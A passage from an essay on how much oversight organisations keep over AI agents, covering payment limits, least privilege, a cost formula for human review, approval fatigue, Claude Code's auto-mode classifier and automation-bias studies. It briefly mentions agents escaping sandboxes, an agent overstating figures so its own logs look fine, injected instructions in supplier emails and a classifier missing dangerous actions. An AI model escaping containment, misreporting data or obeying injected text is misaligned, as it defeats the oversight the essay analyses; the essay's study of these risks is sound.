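| Signed constraints (AP2) | Payments to other sellers or above the budget | Whether the goods are needed, or good value |
| Approval of each request (Stripe) | A purchase the customer has not seen | The agent writes the description, and can submit many requests |
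| Single-use token (OpenAI) | A second charge, or a charge by another merchant | Whether it was a sensible purchase in the first place |

Suppose the hospital signs an AP2 mandate that names its 40 approved suppliers and allows up to 2,000 dollars per payment and 2.2 million dollars a month. A checkout mandate can also restrict the goods, but the agent could still spend the whole budget, in 1,100 payments, on approved gloves that no ward needs. AP2's budget is a single total, so the hospital would have to sign a new mandate every day or define its own constraint to keep its daily cap of 100,000 dollars.

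Some limits depend on settings that the customer may never look at. Stripe's wallet can cap spending per transaction, per day and per thirty days, but each cap can also be set to unlimited. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token whose maximum amount the agent itself sets. Besides making payments, an agent can use the wallet to request access to the customer's connected financial accounts, according to Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*. AP2 does not yet cover agents that pass a mandate to other agents.

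These systems work as well as they do because money is easy to count and because someone other than the agent, such as the merchant or the card network, checks the amount before the payment goes through. Most other tools have neither advantage. A mail server can check the address on an email, but it can't easily check whether the message promises a supplier next year's business.

### Access to no more than the task needs

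The general remedy, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give every person and program only the access their task needs. An agent limited in this way would have no access exceeding what the task required, though it could still misuse the access it had.

AI agents should suit this principle better than people do. The hospital would find it expensive to employ one buyer to read suppliers' emails and another to place orders, but it can run as many copies of a model as it likes, each with different access. One copy could read the emails and pass on only a price and a delivery date to a second copy, which would place the orders without seeing the emails. Instructions hidden in a supplier's email would then reach only the copy that can't spend money. Employees also tend to keep old access when they change jobs, and nobody wants to take it away, but removing access from a copy that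 shuts down after each order isn't awkward.

Kanchi argues that least privilege for every task is unachievable at scale. Organisations grant permissions by role and change them slowly, but they assign work by task, and assignments can change every hour. If a hospital employee spent two minutes setting permissions for each of 10,000 orders a month, the work would take 333 hours, or two full-time jobs, and might cancel out the saving from the purchasing agent.

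Software could do this work instead. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes a system that infers which operations a user's request requires and permits only those. OAuth is the usual standard for giving one application access to another, often to a whole mailbox or calendar. The paper's test set has 100 ordinary tasks and 634 hostile actions for the system to catch. Automatic permissions would reduce the number of questions users are asked, but would not improve their answers. The system still asks the user when an agent tries something the request did not imply, and Yan's rule-writers approved two-thirds of the excess actions that reached them in this way.

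Kanchi's experiment suggests that the obstacle is narrower than the argument implies. The program that enforced each agent's assignment needed no extra model calls and caused no delay. It did need an accurate record of which work belonged to whom, which somebody has to keep up to date. This is not much trouble for the purchasing agent, because its orders are much alike and a single set of permissions covers nearly all of them. If 3 percent of orders needed their own permissions, setting them would take 10 hours a month instead of 333.

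The objection is much stronger for a general assistant, because its owner can't predict what it will need. People want such assistants largely because they don't have to list the actions in advance. Here the usefulness of AI does lead people to delegate to it, as the main objection predicts. They do so by giving the assistant a broad set of tools, before anyone has decided to trust it with more.

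### P and D for the purchasing agent

To find the gap, the hospital should list everything each tool permits. Starting from the task would only reproduce the mandate. The last row of the table is a tool the agent does not have yet but a manager might reasonably want to add.

| Tool | P: what the software permits | D: what the hospital has delegated | How to narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock records | Read every department's records | Read the stock levels of approved items | Give the agent a copy that contains only those items |
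| Purchasing account | Order any of 20,000 items from any of 500 suppliers, up to the account's balance | Reorder 1,000 approved items from 40 suppliers, within the spending caps | Enter the same lists and caps in the purchasing software |
| Email | Send any message or file to any address | Nothing stated | Allow only approved suppliers' addresses, and standard forms for routine questions |
| Running code, to forecast demand | Run any program and contact any machine on the network | Forecast demand for approved items | Use a separate computer with no network connection and no stored passwords |

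The email row shows a gap in the mandate, which forbids the agent to sign contracts but has no other rules about what it may write to suppliers. The agent could hint at future orders in return for a discount without clearly breaking any of the mandate's terms. Ana Ruiz, the head of purchasing, should decide what the agent may discuss before she decides which addresses it can email.

She also needs a check on actions within D, because narrowing P does not affect them. If the agent overstates how quickly a ward uses gloves, every order that follows will still be for an approved item, from an approved supplier and below the cap. The log would look fine because the agent supplied the figures in it, so someone would have to go to the ward and count the boxes.

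## When human review is worth its cost

Staff can't do other work while they count boxes on a ward or read an order before it goes out, so a hospital that checks everything its purchasing agent does may spend more on checking than it saves. The main objection, that usefulness itself drives ever more delegation, depends only on this expense. Once a system makes few enough mistakes, a sensible principal stops checking it, even if everyone has been careful and the system hasn't persuaded anyone of anything.

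### The review threshold

Let p be the probability that an order is wrong, L the loss from an error that goes through, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of reviewing one order. Without review, the hospital expects to lose pL on each order. With review, it pays c and still expects to lose (1 − d)pL, because the reviewer misses some errors. Review is therefore worth its cost as long as

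c + (1 − d)pL < pL

which simplifies to dpL > c. The two sides are equal at the review threshold:

p* = c / (dL)

A review costs the hospital 5 dollars and an uncaught error costs it 1,000. The 0.5 percent threshold given at the start holds only if reviewers catch every error. If they catch 80 percent of errors, the threshold p* rises to 5/800, or 0.625 percent.

Reviewing all 10,000 orders costs 50,000 dollars a month. If the agent gets 1 percent of them wrong, reviewers catch 80 of the 100 errors and save 80,000 dollars, so the hospital comes out 30,000 dollars ahead. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.3 percent, reviewers still catch 80 percent of the errors, but that is now only 24 out of 30. Catching them saves 24,000 dollars, so the hospital loses 26,000 dollars a month on review.

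The threshold depends heavily on the other quantities. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the agent's error rate starts at 2 percent and halves every year.

| Situation | Review threshold | Bad orders in 10,000 | When the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 80 percent of errors | 0.625% | 62.5 | After 20 months |
| Bored reviewers catch 20 percent | 2.5% | 250 | Already there |
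| The hospital bears a tenth of the loss | 6.25% | 625 | Already there |
| An error costs a million dollars | 0.000625% | 0.0625, or one in 16 months | After nearly 12 years |

In the second row, the hospital has a reason to stop review sooner because a reviewer who catches few errors saves little, even though bad reviewers might seem to call for more review. Reviewers also tend to get more bored as the agent improves, because errors become rare and looking for them feels pointless. In that case, the threshold for stopping review rises as the error rate falls.

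In the third row, most of the loss falls on someone other than the hospital, such as a patient whose operation it has to postpone. At any error rate between 0.625 and 6.25 percent, review would be worth its cost if everyone's losses counted, but the hospital saves money by skipping it. A court or regulator could change that by making the hospital pay for the whole loss.

The million-dollar threshold is so low that the hospital could hardly ever show that the agent's error rate was below it. A rough statistical rule is that if n trials produce no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. The ordinary threshold of 0.625 percent would require 480 faultless orders, and the agent places that many in a day and a half. The million-dollar threshold would require 480,000, which would take four years, and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then.

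### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that each order has a known and independent chance of error, but in practice errors often occur together. An error rate of 0.1 percent could mean ten unrelated mistakes a month, costing 10,000 dollars. It could also mean that the agent makes no mistakes in 999 months out of 1,000 and gets every order wrong in the other one, perhaps because an update swapped two columns in the stock records. The average is the same, but the bad month would cost 10 million dollars at 1,000 dollars an order, and probably more, because a ward that runs out of gloves can't borrow any if the other wards have none.

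Errors that occur together are also easier to find. Checking ten random orders a day would cost the hospital 50 dollars, or 3 percent of what it costs to check them all. If every order were wrong, even a reviewer who notices only one error in five would have an 89 percent chance of noticing at least one on the first day. This assumes that the chance of noticing each error is independent of the others. A reviewer who doesn't know what size of glove the ward needs would miss a wrong size in all ten orders. So the hospital should stop checking every order at the threshold, but checking some of them is still worthwhile far below it.

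Rare disasters are harder, because they distort the hospital's estimate of L. Suppose that out of 1,000 errors, 999 cost 100 dollars each and one costs 900,100. The average is 1,000 dollars, as before. With 30 errors a month, the expensive one occurs only about once in 33 months. Until it does, the average loss in the hospital's records will be 100 dollars, and anyone who puts that into the formula will get a threshold of 6.25 percent, which is ten times too high.

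Review also supplies the figures used in the formula. Once a hospital stops reviewing orders, it no longer knows p, and if a new version of the model makes more mistakes, the hospital may learn of it only from complaints.

### How closely users watch a coding agent

Most principals have probably never written down a formula like this, but their behaviour shows how much checking they consider worthwhile. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined this behaviour in two datasets. One came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where researchers could follow whole sessions. The other was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. To protect privacy, Claude did the classifying and nobody read the underlying conversations.

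By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could turn this off and approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users (a turn lasts from the user's message until Claude stops). Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

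Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Users therefore need to watch it less, provided it asks at the right moments, which the study did not establish.

Users let the agent run for longer, too. A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, but the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust contributed as well as growing capability. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the rule, which predicts less checking when there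 are fewer errors.

Anthropic concluded that use lagged behind capability, and called the difference a deployment overhang. The evaluator METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in practice lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures measure different things, since a model may finish five hours of human work in much less time. The better evidence for a lag is that people gave models more freedom even between releases, so they had evidently been giving the existing models less than those models could handle.

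In the sample from other companies' agents, 73 percent of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73 percent is an upper bound. When researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes classified calls as involving a human when none was involved, but its classifications of no human involvement were nearly always correct. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest ones (87 percent).

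The 0.8 percent of actions that are irreversible could still account for most of the expected damage. If all actions are equally likely to go wrong, and an irreversible mistake does a thousand times as much damage as a reversible one, they account for almost nine-tenths of it. Anthropic warns that its averages can hide the riskiest uses. Its sample included agents that retrieved patients' medical records or moved reactive chemicals in laboratories, although some of the riskiest activity probably came from tests.

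### Approval fatigue and what replaced the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people approve about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. It attributes the figure partly to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the rate had reached 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

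A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are tired, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much stronger evidence of fatigue. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

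These measured values of d are far below the 80 percent assumed for the hospital. With the hospital's costs, a catch rate of 17 percent gives a threshold of 2.9 percent, and a catch rate of 5 percent gives a threshold of 10 percent, so review might be worth its cost in the morning but not by the afternoon. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People probably do better when their own files are at risk, but a sixfold improvement would be surprising.

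Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for the requests, has another model approve actions. This classifier first makes a quick decision that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons more carefully about the actions it flagged. It receives what the user asked for and what the agent is trying to do, but its designers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

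In an early evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who approved every action carefully. The later experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval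 for risky work.

We can also use the experiment to calculate how much a human adds to the classifier. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. If the hospital already had a classifier this good and reviewers this inattentive, paying 5 dollars for a human to check an order as well would make sense only if the agent got nearly nine in ten orders wrong. Automatic review can therefore remove the financial case for human review even when the agent has not improved.

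Anthropic had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to drop approval requests, because it sells Claude Code and customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 percent more code changes. It made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams in August, and extended it to most of its apps in October. A quarter of interactive sessions had begun with all checks bypassed, so for the users who ran them, auto mode restored a check. But users who had never chosen a setting moved from human to automatic review because Anthropic changed the default. In such cases, the vendor makes much of the decision about how much to delegate.

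### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output, measured as pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer, rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met its target.

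AI probably did not cause all of that rise. He et al. compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and attributed a 1.46-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the rise happened across all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI. The typical change became larger, so developers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

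Reviewers could not keep up because the number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that received an automated review | 19% | 84% |

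The number of changes without human review grew faster than their share, because the total was also growing. For every 100 changes in early 2025, roughly 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were about 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, a ninefold increase. Humans also reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

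In the formula's terms, c had gone up. Reviewers' salaries may not have changed, but their time had become scarcer because more work was waiting for review. The company responded as the rule would predict, and there was no visible damage to suggest it had gone too far. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same codebase than a new feature. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are coarse. The measures miss undiscovered security flaws and code that has become hard to maintain, both of which are typical of the rare or delayed losses that make a threshold look higher than it is.

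This company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' spending on it, so other companies may have changed less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that did. The gap disappeared once the analysis weighted contributors appropriately, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. The rate for the same kind of contributor was already about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so the low rate is partly older than the agents.

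### Checking inside the AI companies

Google still has people check AI's work, even though AI companies should be the first to stop because they have the best models and know them well. AI now writes 75 percent of Google's new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives a more informative figure, which is that about 88 percent of code changes at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also concludes that AI had not significantly accelerated the laboratory's research as a whole.

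People still had to steer or contribute to 88 percent of the changes, which is a good reason to doubt that they had already handed over the whole job. It is much weaker evidence that they reviewed the changes, because someone can steer a change by typing two sentences of instructions and never read the result. The other 12 percent needed neither steering nor a contribution, and at a company of Google's size that is a great deal of code.

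Other companies use different measures. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75 percent of one kind of complex coding task (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work, but some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, and they probably do not read most of what those agents write.

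These figures also go out of date quickly. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Humans could still be steering most changes, but the October report had described a smaller role for AI.

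### Does competition force firms to stop checking?

In a 2024 paper, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors argued that as AI systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions, or risk being outcompeted". The journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes this passage in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025) and calls it a failure of imagination.

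Lee had experienced approval fatigue himself. When Claude Code asked permission to run a command, he often did not understand the request, and he soon gave it blanket permission for many common commands. He concluded that approving every step is the wrong kind of supervision. The user can instead give the agent a closed workspace with only the access the task needs, let it finish, and then judge the result. Organisations already make important decisions in a similar way, with people reviewing a written proposal before anyone carries it out.

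He adds that carrying out a plan usually takes as long as the physical work requires. If an AI system designs a factory in five minutes and construction takes two years, a month spent reviewing the design hardly delays the opening. Industries such as banking, medicine and aviation could already be far more productive with less oversight, but they keep it because the harm from a serious mistake would outweigh the benefit of extra speed.

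Anthropic's data support Lee on the value of reviewing proposals. Claude Code's users reject only 3 percent of requests to perform a single action but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently read a proposal when it is short enough to understand and comes before the work begins.

The argument from physical pace covers the delay that review causes but not the labour. An order for gloves can wait an hour for a reviewer without harming anyone, because gloves take days to arrive, but the review still costs 5 dollars. The labour matters less for large decisions, but there is still a rate of serious flaws below which review isn't worth its cost. If reviewing a factory's design costs 500,000 dollars and catches half of all serious flaws, each of which would cost 20 million dollars, that rate is 5 percent, and an AI system could well get below it.

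Lee has a better argument for why review would continue even then. A chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise she forgot to mention something, or may know things from private conversations that never reached the system. These errors come from the principal's instructions, so a more capable system could ask better questions but couldn't eliminate all of them by itself. This sets a minimum for p when decisions are large and unlike earlier ones. The argument gives little support for reviewing routine decisions, such as the ten-thousandth order for gloves.

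He predicted that as agents took over routine coding, programmers would spend more time on review and releases would become more rigorous. That prediction has fared badly so far. At the company that He et al. studied, agents wrote about 90 percent of changes by the end, but the typical reviewer commented on no more changes than before. The extra capacity went into producing more code. His confidence in closed workspaces also seems too high now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of theirs, in July. One of his readers had warned that such a workspace can't hold a system capable of hacking its way out.

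The evidence on careful industries mostly supports Lee but does not settle much. In Anthropic's study, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Medicine and finance may be holding back because mistakes there are serious. Or they may just be slower to adopt AI, since a programmer can test code by running it, while checking a diagnosis takes about as much expertise as making one. Garner Health, a health company, has already made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The decision concerned its software development, and Anthropic chose the example to promote the product, but it shows that some work in careful industries still faces pressure to check less.

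Bengio and Hinton's argument depends on the size of the saving. If the hospital stops reviewing at an error rate of 0.3 percent, it saves 26,000 dollars a month on purchases of 2 million, or 1.3 percent. A rival hospital that keeps its reviewers will not go bankrupt over that difference. A software company whose rival releases twice as much is at much greater risk, and a trading firm or an army may lose within seconds if it waits for a human. "Forced" is also too strong a word for what has happened so far. The software company cut its share of human review after its own management set a target, and the study does not show that competitors forced it to.

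Competition can also favour checking. A firm that stops reviewing while review still saves more than it costs (dpL > c) loses money, and a more careful rival gains on it. Review puts a firm at a disadvantage only where it costs the firm more than it saves. This would be harmless if firms bore all of their own losses and estimated them correctly. The danger is greatest where they do neither, because competition then rewards firms that stop checking too early, while those that continue pay for a benefit that mostly goes to other people. Governments can correct this through liability or by requiring review, as long as they leave some freedom in how it is done. Anthropic argues, with some support from its own data, that requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

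### Which orders the hospital should review

A single threshold for all 10,000 orders would be a mistake, because the losses differ so much. In the following table, reviewers again catch 80 percent of errors. The last two kinds of order need a longer review by Ana Ruiz, the head of purchasing, which costs 30 dollars.

| Kind of order | Loss from an error | Review threshold | Agent's error rate | Review every one? |
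|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies | 100 dollars | 6.25% | 0.3% | No, a few at random |
| Gloves and other ward supplies | 1,000 dollars | 0.625% | 0.3% | No, ten at random each day |
| Payment to a supplier's new bank account | 50,000 dollars | 0.075% | 2% | Yes |
| Implant for a particular patient | 100,000 dollars | 0.0375% | 0.3% | Yes |

The agent is equally accurate with gloves and implants, but only the implant orders are worth checking one by one. If there are 50 implant orders a month, reviewing them costs $1,500 and prevents an average loss of $12,000. Under the hospital's mandate, only unusual prices or quantities and changes of bank details go to Ruiz, so an order for the wrong implant at the normal price and quantity would go through without review.

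The hospital also has to find its real figures. It can take c from the payroll and estimate p from the random checks. For L, it should consider what the worst plausible error would cost as well as what past errors did cost. It can measure d as Anthropic did, by putting deliberate mistakes in the reviewers' queue, while making sure none can reach a supplier. If the reviewers catch only 4 out of 20, then by the formula, review will not be worth its cost, but the hospital should try giving them fewer orders before it gives up on review.

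## How far people defer to its advice

An AI purchasing agent that can only recommend a hospital's orders still decides what reaches the wards if Ana Ruiz, the head of purchasing, approves everything it suggests. Reviewers protect the hospital only if they reject the agent's suggestions when they are wrong.

### How advice can settle a decision

Organisations want AI advisers partly to sort incoming cases, propose options and condense long documents. Park points out that a system that does this can gain real authority even while managers keep the right to sign off.

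Ruiz has 40 approved suppliers. If the agent shows her three, she can choose freely among them, but the agent has already rejected the other 37. If it describes one as cheap and another as reliable, she will probably weigh price against reliability and may not think to ask about delivery times. Her estimate of how many gloves a ward needs will also tend to stay close to the first number she sees, an effect called anchoring. With less than a minute for each order, she has no time to look up the other suppliers or work out her own number.

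Even a perfectly rational manager with plenty of time can be influenced this way, as the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011. Suppose that 30 of 100 new products are worth buying, and that Ruiz will buy a product if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. She buys none without any information and 30 with full information. Now suppose the agent recommends all 30 good products and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the recommended products are good, so Ruiz is willing to buy all 60, even if she knows exactly how the agent chose them. She buys twice as many as she would with full information, although the agent has told her nothing false. She can avoid this only by getting information from somewhere else.

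### Reasonable reliance and automation bias

Following advice is often the right thing to do. If 0.3 percent of the agent's recommendations are wrong, and Ruiz would get 5 percent of orders wrong working alone at the same speed, then over 10,000 orders she would make 30 mistakes by always following the agent and 500 by ignoring it. Following it is the better choice, even though someone who later looked only at the 30 mistakes might think her careless.

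The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Ruiz shows this bias if she approves an order for more gloves when her screen shows that the ward already has a year's supply, but not if she approves a wrong order that looked right in every respect. Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system didn't mention it.

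Whether Ruiz defers to the agent sensibly or lazily matters for judging her, but much less for judging the agent's power. The agent decides what the hospital buys in either case. Sensible deference may even be harder to limit, because telling her to be more careful wouldn't fix it.

Early research on automation bias came largely from aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, but they knew the gauges were more reliable. When the aid failed to report a problem, these students noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness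 Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, attributed such errors to how people divide limited attention, since someone with several things to watch tends to neglect the one a machine is already watching.

### What people do with wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. Those participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent if it was wrong.

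The second figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Accuracy on the puzzles is a fairer comparison. It fell from 46 percent without the chatbot to 32 percent when the chatbot was wrong. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77 percent compared with 65 percent), although about half of its answers were wrong.

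Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined 36 and 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 and 3 percent for people who could consult it. The effect was just as strong in a later experiment that showed participants the AI's answer without their asking for it. This is a serious problem for any organisation that expects staff to refer doubtful cases upward, because staff must first notice that they are in doubt.

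Professionals can also defer too readily to AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| People and task | Accuracy without AI | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
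|---|---|---|---|
| Public, puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Public, film details (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 28% | Not tested | 10% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Not tested | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Not tested | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped the radiologists, but when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. Training may not be enough to prevent such errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered recommendations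 with planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

In all of these experiments, the AI was set up to be wrong far more often than any product people would keep using. Participants who trusted it may have done so because similar tools had worked well for them, and the researchers exploited that trust. The results therefore give a fair idea of what happens when advice is wrong, but not of how often having advice leaves people worse off. Shaw told PsyPost that the puzzles demonstrated the effect cleanly but were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

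### When people ignore the advice

People also reject advice they should have taken. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

Expertise and a stake in the task seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while most of the nine used paid online workers who knew and cared little about the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI tool raised false alarms on brain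 scans. Inexperienced readers judged these scans clear in 19 of 30 readings without the tool, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged them clear in 19 of 30 both times. With only nine readers, the study doesn't outweigh the mammogram experiment, but it shows that experts don't always defer to the tool.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. Researchers could not tell which notes came from doctors who had received the chatbot's material. The doctors evidently weren't copying it, though it could have influenced them in ways the notes didn't show.

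### Judges and risk scores

The best field evidence comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides within minutes how to release someone awaiting trial. In many places a simple statistical tool estimates the risk that the person will miss court or commit another offence, and recommends what to do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of such research, *Man and Machine* (2026), calls it the first field trial of its kind. Judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time, but across 1,891 cases their decisions were no more or less accurate than decisions made without it.

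Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges show no sign of over-reliance. They also cite a study from Virginia in which the influence of such a tool declined over time. But the 70 percent figure can't show whether judges rely too much on the tool, because they would have made many of the same decisions without the recommendation.

A study of judges in Kentucky found a larger effect. The judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high, but from June 2011 they also received a recommendation not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared these defendants with high-risk ones, who were not covered by the recommendation. Lenient decisions became 50 percent more common. Some of this increase came from judges who had previously ignored the scores, so Albright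 estimates that the recommendation itself raised leniency by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases.

The judges had apparently learned nothing new about the defendants. Leniency rose by about 15 percentage points even for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, whom judges could already identify as low-risk without the tool. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes who gets the blame. A judge who releases someone against the tool's advice is solely responsible if that person commits a crime, but a judge who followed the advice can share the blame with the tool's designers. If that is right, people may defer to a system they don't particularly trust, and telling them that it makes mistakes will not stop them.

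Many judges in another city would have made better decisions if they had deferred more to a tool's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared the results of judges' overrides with the results if the tool had released the same share of defendants. The overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nine in ten judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 percent would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. The other tenth did better than the tool because they made good use of facts that weren't available to it, such as a defendant's mental health.

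In Dane County, however, the tool recommended cash bail too often, and following it every time would have produced more mistakes than the judges made alone. The right amount of deference therefore depends on both the tool and the person. Angelova and colleagues' best judges were similar to the rest in age, politics and years of experience, so an organisation probably can't identify such people from their CVs and has to test them instead.

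### Deference in private conversations

Most people who take advice from AI are not judges or doctors, and nobody checks what they do with it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic published in January, examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Other models classified the conversations, to protect users' privacy. The study looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

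- distorting the user's beliefs about reality
- replacing the user's value judgements with the AI's
- taking over actions that ought to express the user's own values, such as writing every message to a partner

Deference alone did not count, because it can be perfectly healthy.

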